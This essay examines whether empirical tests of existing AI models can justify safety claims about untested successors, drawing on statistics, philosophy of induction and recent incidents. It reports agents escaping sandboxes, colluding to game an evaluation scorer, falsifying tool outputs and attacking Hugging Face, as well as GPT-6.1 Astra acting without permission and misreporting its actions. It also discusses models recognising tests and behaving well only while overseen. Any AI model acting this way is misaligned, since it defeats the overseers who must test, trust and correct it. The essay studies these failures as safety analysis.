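# Can unverifiable safety claims be justified by empirical checks?

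## Safety claims that go beyond what can be tested

A safety claim is a statement that a given system will not cause a specified harm under specified conditions of use. Engineers make such claims about bridges, drug makers about medicines, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) about language models and the software agents they build from them. They usually support a claim by testing the system itself. Sometimes nobody can test that system, and they have to test something else, such as an earlier version or a simulation. Engineers and regulators must then judge how well those tests support the claim, which is a case of the old problem in the philosophy of science of how observations of some things can justify statements about others.

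Suppose a developer has built and tested an AI model, M. In several thousand trials, M refused every dangerous request and never went beyond its instructions. The developer now plans a more capable successor, N, which will work without supervision for days, whereas M worked for only an hour. Before paying to train N, the developer wants to claim that it will be safe, but has test results only for M.

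Some AI safety assessments cover models that do not exist yet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before certain frontier training runs continue, and so before the finished model exists. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* describes that work as progress in assessing whether "a new model, or near-future models" could pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control, although METR did not have the near-future models to test.

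### What the argument from M to N consists of

An empirical check is any observation that could count for or against a claim, whether from a test, a trial, an experiment or an operating record. The target system, here N, is the system the safety claim is about. A stand-in system, here M, is one that people test instead because the target is absent or too dangerous to test. A simulation or a smaller copy of the planned model could also serve as a stand-in.

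Results from a stand-in bear on the target only with the help of a linking premise, an assumption that carries a result from the tested systems or conditions to the untested ones. Written out, the developer's argument contains two of them:

1. M caused no harm in the tests.
2. If M caused no harm in the tests, M will cause none in ordinary use.
3. If M will cause no harm in ordinary use, neither will N.
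4. Therefore N will cause no harm in ordinary use.

Step 1 is what the developer observed. Steps 2 and 3 are linking premises, the first about conditions and the second about systems. Testing M in more varied conditions can strengthen the case for step 2 while doing very little for step 3.

Step 3 can be false. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model adheres to what people want from it. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Anyone who had inferred its behavior from the older model's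 results would have been wrong. OpenAI learned this by testing GPT-6.1 Astra itself, but a developer still deciding whether to build N cannot yet test N.

Verifying a claim means establishing that it is true, and refuting it means establishing that it is false. Evidence E confirms a claim S if it makes S more probable, that is, if P(S | E) > P(S). People often use "confirmed" to mean "settled", but here it has the weaker sense. For example, M's clean record might raise the probability that N is safe from 60 to 70 per cent, which would confirm the claim without verifying it. If M had failed its tests, that would not have refuted the claim about N, since the developer might repair the fault between M and N.

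### Three senses of "unverifiable"

A safety claim can be unverifiable in principle or in practice. It is unverifiable in principle if no possible series of observations would establish it. One example is "N will never cause a catastrophe, whatever anyone does with it". A single catastrophe would refute this claim, but no record of safe use would establish it, because there could always be another use. A claim is unverifiable in practice if the observations that would settle it are possible but too expensive, slow or dangerous to make. For example, giving N control of the national power grid for a year would settle the claim that it will run the grid for that long without causing a blackout, but no sensible operator would agree to that.

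Other claims can't be verified yet but can be later. For example, the developer may have a list of a thousand dangerous requests and claim that N will refuse every one. Anybody with access can check this once N is finished, but not before.

Waiting for N therefore solves only part of the problem. It does not make the claim about all possible uses testable, and the claim about the power grid would be too dangerous to test even when N is available. The developer also cannot always wait, because it must decide whether to train N before N exists. If the harm could occur during training or testing, a check on the finished model comes too late.

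### Four reasons why a target cannot be tested

The most obvious reason a safety claim can't be tested is that its target does not exist yet. The developer is in this situation until training produces N. The other reasons can still apply afterward.

The second is that the test could cause the harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. According to its first public account (OpenAI 2026), the company left off the filters that stop released models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity because it wanted to know the most that its models could do. OpenAI meant the agents to stay inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no open route to the internet, but they got out. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI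 models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the break-in the next day.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, then investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the evaluation, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

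OpenAI left the filters off so that it could measure the model alone rather than the model and its safeguards together. So a test that is more faithful to the worst case may also be more dangerous. To start the evaluation at all, OpenAI had to rely on the safety claim that the sandboxes would hold agents as capable as these. Any experience with earlier models supported that claim only through a premise linking those models to the new ones, and that premise turned out to be false.

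However, OpenAI had evidence against its containment, so the incident was not purely bad luck with an untestable claim. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI says that an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May, and that agents compromised the same internal service again before the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The company concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The independent evidence is also narrower than OpenAI's own. Greenblatt states that the investigators looked almost only at 7 to 13 July and did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so the company's claim that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the attack rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

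OpenAI has since changed its practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxes alone, and it describes having teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of the company's new containment. This is a sensible check, but it again relies on stand-ins, using OpenAI's strongest current models in place of the stronger ones that the containment will have to hold later.

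A third obstacle is that some accidents are too rare to show up in testing. If N would cause a serious accident once in a hundred million uses, ten thousand trials will almost certainly all go well. The developer will have learned little about the accident, which will still happen if N has enough users.

Finally, the system may behave differently when someone tests it, which would make its tested behaviour a poor guide to how it behaves otherwise. Because of this possibility, METR examined GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and judged this unlikely. In its September guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

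### Karnofsky's four analogies

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) is an early and influential statement of these difficulties for AI. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, begins with car safety, where he thinks testing mostly works. Manufacturers crash test cars to learn roughly what a real crash would do. Drivers try new cars on quiet roads, where they will probably notice a faulty steering wheel. If a fault is missed, the worst result is usually a handful of accidents and a recall. He wishes AI safety research worked the same way, but gives four reasons to doubt that it does.

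He calls the first the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while concealing his doping. Suppose a developer changes the training of a deceptive model and then detects fewer deceptions. The count could have fallen because the model became more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would be caught, and the count alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

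In Shakespeare's play, King Lear divides his kingdom between two daughters who flatter him while he has power and turn on him once he has given it up. Karnofsky's King Lear problem is that an AI system may behave well while people can modify it or shut it down, and badly once they no longer can. This differs from the Armstrong problem because Armstrong was already cheating when he was tested, and a better drug test would have detected it. An AI system in the daughters' position might do nothing wrong during the test, so even a better test of its behaviour would detect no misconduct. Nor can people cleanly test what happens after they lose control, because a faithful test would require them to lose it.

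The lab mice problem is that researchers may have to study stand-ins for the systems they are worried about. Karnofsky wrote that in 2022 few AI systems seemed to deceive or manipulate their supervisors, so researchers who wanted to prevent such behaviour were like doctors who could experiment only on mice. The first contact problem concerns systems with abilities far beyond those of humans. Karnofsky compares preparing for them to preparing to meet extraterrestrials, because there has been nothing comparable to extrapolate from. The developer would not even know which linking premise to propose.

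Karnofsky's list includes all of the four reasons given earlier except rarity. He worries mainly about systems whose bad behaviour depends on the situation, and such behaviour need not be rare once the situation arises.

The lab mice problem has changed the most since he wrote. He expected it to be temporary because researchers would eventually have systems that showed the behaviour of interest, though he worried that by then events might move too fast for the research to help. His prediction about such systems has largely come true, and researchers can now study agent misbehaviour directly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Greenblatt writes that in the Hugging Face case, more than 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained tool outputs that the agents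 had deliberately falsified, though the examples he saw were crude trials and the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. But researchers are studying M, which is still an imperfect stand-in for N, as mice are for humans, and the same problem recurs with each new generation of models.

### Three claims that cannot all stand

Under the tests-only standard, people may rely on a safety claim only if empirical checks have established it. Relying on a claim means doing something that would be reckless if the claim were false, such as starting to train N. This rule about evidence is different from the verification criterion, a theory of meaning proposed by the logical empiricists, a group of philosophers and scientists active mainly in Vienna and Berlin in the 1920s and 1930s. Under that criterion, a non-analytic sentence, one whose truth does not follow from the meanings of its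 words alone, has factual meaning only if experience could verify it. Someone who dismisses talk of N's safety as empty because nobody can test it is confusing the two rules.

The claim that N will refuse the thousand requests on the developer's list meets the verification criterion, since anyone can describe the observations that would verify it. Under the tests-only standard, the developer still may not rely on the claim today. Refuting the criterion as a theory of meaning therefore does not affect the demand for tests, and a developer cannot answer a regulator's request for evidence by pointing out that claims about N are meaningful.

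The tests-only standard has obvious appeal, particularly after an incident like the one in July. The trouble is that it conflicts with two other claims which are also hard to give up:

1. A safety claim may be relied on only if empirical checks have established it.
2. Some safety claims about untested systems may be relied on.
3. Every safety claim about an untested system needs a linking premise that has not itself been tested.

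The first two claims do not quite contradict each other on their own, because checks on M might by themselves establish something about N. The third claim rules this out. If the argument for N's safety needs a premise that no check has established, then the checks have not established its conclusion either, and by the first claim nobody may rely on it. Since N was an arbitrary example, the second claim would then be false, so the three claims cannot all be true.

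On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers cannot do this by testing the more powerful system, because it has not been built. The proposal is workable if they can instead test existing systems and argue that the results will carry over, but anyone who accepts it on those terms accepts the untested premise that they will.

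Giving up the second claim would mean relying on no safety claim about N until N had passed its tests. Applied strictly, this tests-only standard would forbid some of the tests it requires. Where N could do serious damage during its first test, running that test already relies on the claim that the containment will hold N. Car makers mostly avoid this problem because the harm a new car can do on a test track is limited, whether or not the car is safe.

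Giving up the first claim allows untested premises into the argument, so someone has to say which ones are acceptable and why. Otherwise, a developer could justify any system by assuming that it will resemble a safe one.

A developer might deny the third claim and propose to test the linking premise by checking how well each past model's results predicted its successor's behaviour. That record would be useful, though it would include at least one failure, GPT-6.1 Astra. But even a record with no failures would be about other pairs of models. To apply it to M and N, the developer must assume that this pair will follow the same pattern as the earlier ones, and that assumption is another linking premise.

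## What a finite number of tests can show

If the developer makes claims only about M, which it can test as often as it likes, it needs no premise linking M to N. But some claims about M cannot be verified by any number of tests, and which ones depends first on their logical form.

"M never reveals a user's password" is a universal claim because it covers every use of M. One leaked password refutes it, but no finite number of uses without a leak verifies it. The reverse is true of "M can write a working computer virus", which requires only that M succeed once. One working virus verifies it, but no number of failed attempts refutes it, since a better prompt might have worked. The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry.

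Most safety claims are universal. "M cannot write a working virus" is universal because it covers every attempt that anybody could make. A developer therefore can't avoid the difficulty by claiming that M lacks a dangerous ability, rather than that M will never use it.

Tests can neither verify nor refute some other claims, such as "Whenever an operator tells M to stop, it eventually stops". If M is still running an hour after the command, it may stop later, and even if it does stop, it may not stop the next time. Adding a ten-second deadline makes the claim refutable, because a single run past the deadline would disprove it.

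### Safety properties as closed sets

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this difference precise for computer programs. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its possible runs belong to the set.

A property P is a safety property if, for every run σ that violates P, there is a number i such that every run starting with the first i states of σ also violates P. "M never reveals a password" is a safety property because once M has revealed one, nothing it does later can undo that. "M eventually stops" is not a safety property, because M could still stop after any finite stretch of running. Alpern and Schneider call this second kind a liveness property, and they prove that every property combines a safety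 property with a liveness property. For example, "M asks before every purchase and eventually completes the order" combines the safety property of asking first with the liveness property of completing the order.

They also report an observation by the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin that the safety properties are exactly the closed sets of runs. Two runs are close if they are identical for a long time before they differ. A set is closed if it contains every run that its members come arbitrarily close to. If P is a safety property and every finite beginning of a run could also be the beginning of a run in P, then the whole run must be in P, because otherwise some finite stretch would have ruled that out. The set of runs that eventually stop is not closed, because runs that stop after a thousand steps, a million steps and so on can come closer and closer to a run that never stops, which is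 not in the set.

When applied to safety claims, the definition requires the harm to happen at a definite point, so a gradual harm, such as users slowly losing a skill, fits only after someone sets a threshold. The definition also concerns the states that actually occur, but a tester may see only some of them. If M leaks a password and the tester reads only M's own account of what it did, the leak refutes the claim without the tester knowing.

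### Replacing "never" with a low rate

Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, ask what an investigator can learn without risking error. A method verifies a hypothesis, in their sense, if it never asserts anything false and eventually settles on the hypothesis if it is true. They show that such a method exists exactly when the hypothesis is an open set. For example, someone watching an unknown program can verify that it halts by waiting until it does, but cannot verify that it never halts.

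Some claims are both open and closed, so observation can verify them if they are true and refute them if they are false. One example is the claim that M will refuse each of a thousand listed requests, once each. A universal claim with no end date is usually closed but not open, so tests can refute it but not verify it.

Genin and Kelly describe a weaker kind of success, verification in the limit. Someone who asserts that M never leaks passwords, and retracts this at the first leak, will end up with the right opinion whether or not the claim is true. But if it is true, they will never know that their opinion is final. People come to trust a product with a clean record in roughly the same way.

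The first definition is too strict when outcomes depend on chance. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times running, so no sample of tosses strictly rules one out, and nothing interesting about a coin's bias would be verifiable. Genin and Kelly therefore allow errors but limit their probability. A hypothesis H is "verifiable in chance" if, for every error limit α above zero, some sequence of tests announces H with probability at most α at every sample size when H is false, and with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows when H is true. They prove that, for independent samples and under mild technical conditions, the hypotheses verifiable in chance are again exactly the open sets, though these are now sets of probability distributions.

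Their example is the hypothesis that a coin's bias is exactly 0.5. Tests can refute this but not verify it, since a bias of 0.5001 would produce almost the same tosses. Similarly, tests cannot verify that M's failure rate is exactly zero. They can, however, verify in chance that the rate is below one in a thousand, or any other fixed positive bound, so the developer can get a verifiable claim by replacing "never" with such a bound. The theorem doesn't give the number of trials needed, which may be enormous if M's true rate is only just under the bound.

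### The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates both kinds of claim. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the safety team found cases in which the model used external tools when this was unsafe, as well as the unauthorised actions and inaccurate reports already described. Any one of the unauthorised actions refutes the claim that the model always stays within its authorised scope, even though the model had improved in other ways, such as being less "lazy" about difficult tasks. If the model had passed every test, the claim would still have been unproven.

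However, OpenAI cannot have been applying a standard of "never". Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, though the Wall Street Journal's report did not identify them. These statements compare how often, or how badly, the models fail.

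The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, also had failures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had put it through simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the figures do not describe the released product. For GPT-5.5, an even older model, AISI found no such attacks in a smaller set of tests. How much a result of zero shows depends on how many tests were run.

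### The rule of three

Suppose that each trial has the same probability p of failure and that the trials do not influence one another. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how long a clean run must be before it counts seriously against a failure rate of p, set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For example, if AISI's smaller set had held a hundred runs, the zero count for GPT-5.5 would have ruled out only attack rates above about 3 per cent.

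If M's failure rate were one in a thousand or more, it would have at most a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. After 3,000 clean trials, the developer can therefore reject such rates with 95 per cent confidence. The probability that M's rate is below one in a thousand is not necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the trials. Even a rate just under one in a thousand would allow nearly a thousand failures a day if users sent M a million dangerous requests a day.

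If an accident happens once in a hundred million uses, ten thousand trials have about a one in ten thousand chance of revealing it. Ruling out an accident rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 300 million trials without an accident.

If the developer allows for one failure during the tests, it needs about 4.7/p trials rather than 3/p to reach the same confidence. Repairing the fault may well make M safer, but the repaired M is a new system, so on a strict view the count of trials starts again from zero.

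### Rates too low to measure

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and the statistician Susan Paddock, of the American research institute RAND, asked whether test-driving could show that self-driving cars are safe. Human drivers are a demanding benchmark because they have few fatal crashes per mile. Fortune (2016) gives 32,028 deaths on American roads in 2013 and about 3 trillion miles driven in a year. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports Kalra and Paddock's calculation that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95 per cent confidence. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

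When they wrote, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Fortune. Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety. Ten million miles without a death would rule out only death rates above about 30 per 100 million miles, roughly 27 times the benchmark.

Software that controls aircraft has to meet much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli put the usual requirement at a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. Under the rule of three, a target of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years with one copy of the system. Butler and Finelli's main example is ten times stricter, at 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission.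 At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

Butler and Finelli then examine two ways to reduce the amount of testing needed. One is to find and fix faults, watch the failure rate fall, and extrapolate. In an experiment by other researchers, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to these figures and calculated that the program would reach their target after 23 repairs. But the later faults cause failures so rarely that just finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years.

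The other is redundancy. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. For a system that runs once a second, that is a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ an hour. Without the assumption of independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. Independence is a linking premise because it lets results about the separate versions support a conclusion about the whole system.

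John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli point out that, for very reliable systems, such experiments can provide evidence against independence but not for it. If versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal no joint failures, even though that rate may be a thousand times higher than independence implies. A developer who adds a monitoring program to M and multiplies the two failure rates would face the same problem.

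Others outside NASA share this pessimism. Littlewood and Strigini took up the same problem the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), which engineers still cite on the limits of what can be shown about such software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

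Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run thousands of copies of M at once. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can measure very rare failures in a system that gets few inputs in service but can be run quickly in tests. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run it ten times a second, it would need only 1.32 years of testing to meet their ten-hour target. But they warn that someone must also judge whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For an agent that works alone for days, checking the outputs could easily take more effort than running the trials.

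Testing is harder still when the harm also happens without the system or substance under test. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg introduced the term "trans-scientific" for questions that can be asked of science but not answered by it. Mazur, in *Disputes Between Experts*, gives the example of very low-level radiation, where a significant result would take so many mice and scientists that probably nobody would ever run the experiment. Suppose that 10 per cent of mice develop tumours anyway and that a small dose raises this to 10.1 per cent. A good chance of detecting the difference would require more than a million mice in each of two groups. An effect a tenth as large would require a hundred times as many, because the number grows with the inverse square of the effect. In the terms used earlier, the claim that the dose is harmless is unverifiable in practice, because the experiment is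 possible but impracticable, although Mazur describes trans-scientific questions as beyond science "in principle".

### What a clean record predicts

The developer can use the rule of three to determine which failure rates it can reject. Someone deciding whether to use M would rather know how likely M is to keep working. To calculate that, they need a prior, which gives the probability of each failure rate before the tests.

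The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, Bayes's theorem turns this into the density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, which is concentrated near zero. To get the probability that the next m uses are also clean, multiply by (1 − p)ᵐ and average over p:

∫₀¹ (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When the number of future uses, m, equals the number of clean trials, n, the probability that all of those uses will be clean is just over a half. After 3,000 clean trials, then, the next 3,000 uses are about as likely as not to all be clean. For 95 per cent confidence, the developer can look ahead only about 158 uses, a nineteenth of the record. However long the record is, the probability falls towards zero as m grows.

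A uniform prior may sound neutral, but it is severe. Before any test it gives a million clean uses a probability of about one in a million. It also gives no weight at all to a failure rate of exactly zero. A developer who has good reason to think that M cannot fail in the relevant way could fairly object to both. The trouble is that the answer then depends almost entirely on what the developer puts in, as the same 3,000 clean trials show under different priors:

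| Belief before the tests | Probability that the next million uses are clean |
|---|---|
| All failure rates from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.3% |
| 50% that the rate is zero, otherwise all rates equally likely | 99.97% |
| 50% that the rate is zero, otherwise one in 100,000 | 51% |

Under the second prior, the clean record greatly raises the probability that the failure rate is zero, because most of the alternatives are high rates that would have caused failures early on. Under the third prior, it barely changes that probability, because a system that fails once in 100,000 uses would still get through 3,000 trials without a failure 97 per cent of the time.

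To justify near-certainty about a million uses, the developer therefore needs a reason to think even a low failure rate unlikely, and 3,000 trials cannot provide one. The reason might come from how M works. For example, M cannot leak the passwords if it has no access to them. The reason might also come from the long record of other systems built in the same way, but the developer would then be relying on a linking premise again.

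Either reason can be mistaken. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that the expensive analyses offered to show that accidents are sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong", and that wickedness is not the explanation. Suppose an analysis concludes that M cannot leak passwords, but one such analysis in a hundred contains a serious error. The developer then cannot be more than 99 per cent confident in that conclusion unless it has another reason to think M is safe if the analysis is wrong. Engineers have developed conservative Bayesian methods that need only a partly specified prior, and staged release can lengthen the record, but a short record is still weaker evidence than a long one.

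### The tested system and the tested conditions

Every figure so far assumes that people use the same system the developer tested. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion of the RAND calculation, Strigini says that the calculation's conclusion is right, but that it assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A car maker that needed 275 million miles of driving would almost certainly update the software before the fleet had completed them. The miles driven before the update would then count towards the new version only if the update had introduced no new dangers. AI developers also change their models, and the instructions and safeguards around them, after testing.

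The figures also assume that the trials are independent random draws from actual use. Running more copies doesn't guarantee this. The agents in OpenAI's July evaluation shared a message board, so their runs don't count as 1,200 independent trials. A model may also behave differently in a simulation than in actual use. AISI cautioned that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. Attackers also violate the assumption, because they look for inputs on which M fails instead of choosing inputs at random.

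The error from unrepresentative tests can be large, and more testing of the same kind does not reduce it. Suppose 1 per cent of the requests M receives are in a language the testers left out, and M fails on one in a hundred of those requests and no others. Its overall failure rate is one in 10,000. The testers could run a billion trials without seeing a failure and, using the rule of three, calculate an upper limit of three in a billion, which is more than 30,000 times too low.

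## The premise that links tested systems to untested ones

The testers who left out one language assumed that M would treat requests in that language like all the others, and they could not check this with any of their billion trials. The developer's argument from M to N has the same gap. Let X be the observation that M behaved well in its tests, and Y the claim that N will behave well in use. The two linking premises combine into "if X, then Y", and the developer has observed neither this conditional nor Y. Since X is true, the conditional is true only if Y is, so nobody can check it directly without checking Y, and it has to be supported by something other than direct observation.

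### Hume and Goodman

The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised the general problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Bread has nourished people so far, and everyone expects the next loaf to do the same. Hume asked what argument leads from the first fact to the second. A proof is impossible, because we can imagine without contradiction that the next loaf is poisonous. An argument from experience would be circular, because such arguments already assume that the future will resemble the past. Hume concluded that the expectation comes from habit rather than reasoning, though he did not think anyone could or should give it up. The earlier proposal to test the linking premise on past pairs of models is circular in the same way.

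However, Hume's problem applies to every prediction from experience, so it gives no special reason to distrust tests of AI. A more useful problem here comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that even someone who assumes the future will resemble the past still does not know what to expect.

Goodman invented the word "grue", which he defined using a future date. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. Neither pattern has had an exception, but they give different predictions for emeralds first examined after the date, which will be green if the first pattern continues and blue if the second does.

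"Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that whether a definition needs a date depends on the language one starts from. Someone who grew up using "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green".

A simple version of this problem arises for safety. A run of M is "test-good" if it is a test and M behaves well, or if it is not a test and M behaves badly. Every clean test of M is therefore both good and test-good. M will be safe in use if its runs continue to be good, but unsafe if they continue to be test-good. Another thousand clean tests would add a thousand runs to both records.

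Goodman's solution was to prefer predicates that people have often used in past predictions, such as "green". This works well enough for emeralds but helps less with M, because people have also made many successful predictions from the rule that behaviour improves under observation. For example, drivers slow down for speed cameras, and between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during it. Also, an emerald is the same whether or not anyone has examined it, whereas M's behaviour depends on the text it receives, which may contain signs of a test.

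The same gap affects evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose that M correctly answers every question in an exam on dangerous viruses. A table containing only those answers would get the same score but could not answer any new question. To conclude from the score that M is dangerous, the testers have to assume that M did not simply store the answers.

### Yudkowsky's Ponzi scheme

Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this kind of reasoning to AI in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024). He writes about AI risk and expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it. The piece is a dialogue about an investment scheme whose owner, Bernie Bankman, has so far returned 144 per cent of their money to investors who withdrew after two years. The scheme's Spokesperson says this record proves empirically that the next investors will do as well, and that anyone who doubts it is relying on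 theory. Another character, the Epistemologist, answers that the step from past payments to future ones is also a theory, since nobody has observed it.

The two then argue about hidden causes. Bankman may be investing the money well, or he may be paying early investors with later investors' money. Either would explain the payments, and nobody has seen his accounts, but the Spokesperson treats honesty as what the data show and fraud as speculation. Similarly, "M has learned to behave safely" and "M has learned to behave safely in tests" are rival explanations of the same results, and neither is more empirical than the other.

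A third character, the Scientist, partly defends the Spokesperson by suggesting that perhaps people should generalise only within the context in which they made their observations. The Epistemologist replies that any theory can supply a context. Someone who suspects fraud will say that all the payments took place while Bankman was attracting money, and won't expect them to continue once he starts keeping it. A troll could say that every measurement of the electron's mass took place before 2025 and so has no bearing on later years. That context is observable, but physicists would still be right to ignore it. The developer also has to choose which context matters for M. "Tasks lasting under an hour", "requests in English" and "models no more capable than M" all describe the context of the tests, and the test results don't show which description matters.

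The Spokesperson also claims that his forecast is more scientific because it is easier to refute, while the Epistemologist admits that the scheme might survive another two years. The Epistemologist points out that "this coin always lands heads" is also easier to refute than "this coin is fair", but that this is no reason to believe it of every coin found in the street. Being refutable makes a safety claim easier to test, but not more probable.

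Yudkowsky accepts simple extrapolation in some cases, such as the mass of the electron, which has no known parts and which no other evidence suggests will change. In Bankman's case, there is plenty of other evidence, including how hard it is to earn 20 per cent every year. For AI, he imagines a series of models in which the early ones are too weak to plan any harm and later ones are capable enough to conceal their plans. Both behave well when people are watching, so good behaviour alone doesn't distinguish them.

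### Objections to the dialogue

Some readers on the forum LessWrong, where the dialogue appeared, thought that Yudkowsky had made the Spokesperson too stupid. One wrote that a real empiricist would look at all the evidence, including normal rates of return and the history of financial fraud. Another refuted the Spokesperson with his own kind of reasoning, arguing that most people who have offered such lucrative deals were cheats, so Bankman probably is too.

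This is sound advice for investors, and it shows that they can doubt Bankman without special insight into his mind. But it also relies on a linking premise. As another reader replied, the Spokesperson compares Bankman's next payment with his earlier payments, while the objector compares Bankman with other people who made similar offers. The payment record cannot show which comparison is better. Yudkowsky accepts such comparisons only if there is one defensible class of cases and the new case is as similar to its members as they are to one another. N would be the first of the developer's models to work alone for days, so it seems unlikely to meet that condition.

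A reviewer who returned to the dialogue later complained that nobody makes the Spokesperson's argument about AI. The reviewer had looked for examples in 2024 and found none. When someone suggested *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a November 2025 essay by Barnett and colleagues, the reviewer replied that its argument is quite different. Barnett and colleagues reason that if AI models had alien drives, their misbehaviour should look alien, and observe that it mostly looks human. The reviewer thought this inference weak, because a model with alien drives would still use human language to persuade people. But a lecture on hidden causes would not answer Barnett and colleagues' argument, since they accept that there are hidden causes and dispute what those causes are.

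I think this objection succeeds against using the dialogue to argue that AI is dangerous. The need for a linking premise does not favor a pessimistic premise over an optimistic one. That need still counts against anyone who dismisses a risk merely because it has not happened yet, a dismissal that defenders of the dialogue say they often hear.

Another reader objected that simple rules of induction work. A pendulum's motion can be predicted without starting from fundamental physics, and Laplace's rule of succession is often enough to predict the next trial. After n clean trials, this rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will be clean, which is the earlier formula for a uniform prior with m = 1. Machine learning relies on a similar assumption, that new data will come from the same source as the training data.

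These rules work only when their conditions are met. Laplace's rule requires the trials and the future uses to be drawn from the same population. A pollster can meet this condition by choosing names at random from the electoral register. A developer can come close to meeting it for M by testing on a random sample of real requests, but cannot draw a random sample from a population that includes the behaviour of N.

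### Whether models can recognise tests

A hypothesis like "test-good" deserves little attention unless M could plausibly satisfy it. A system shows evaluation awareness when it detects signs that someone is testing it and behaves differently because of them.

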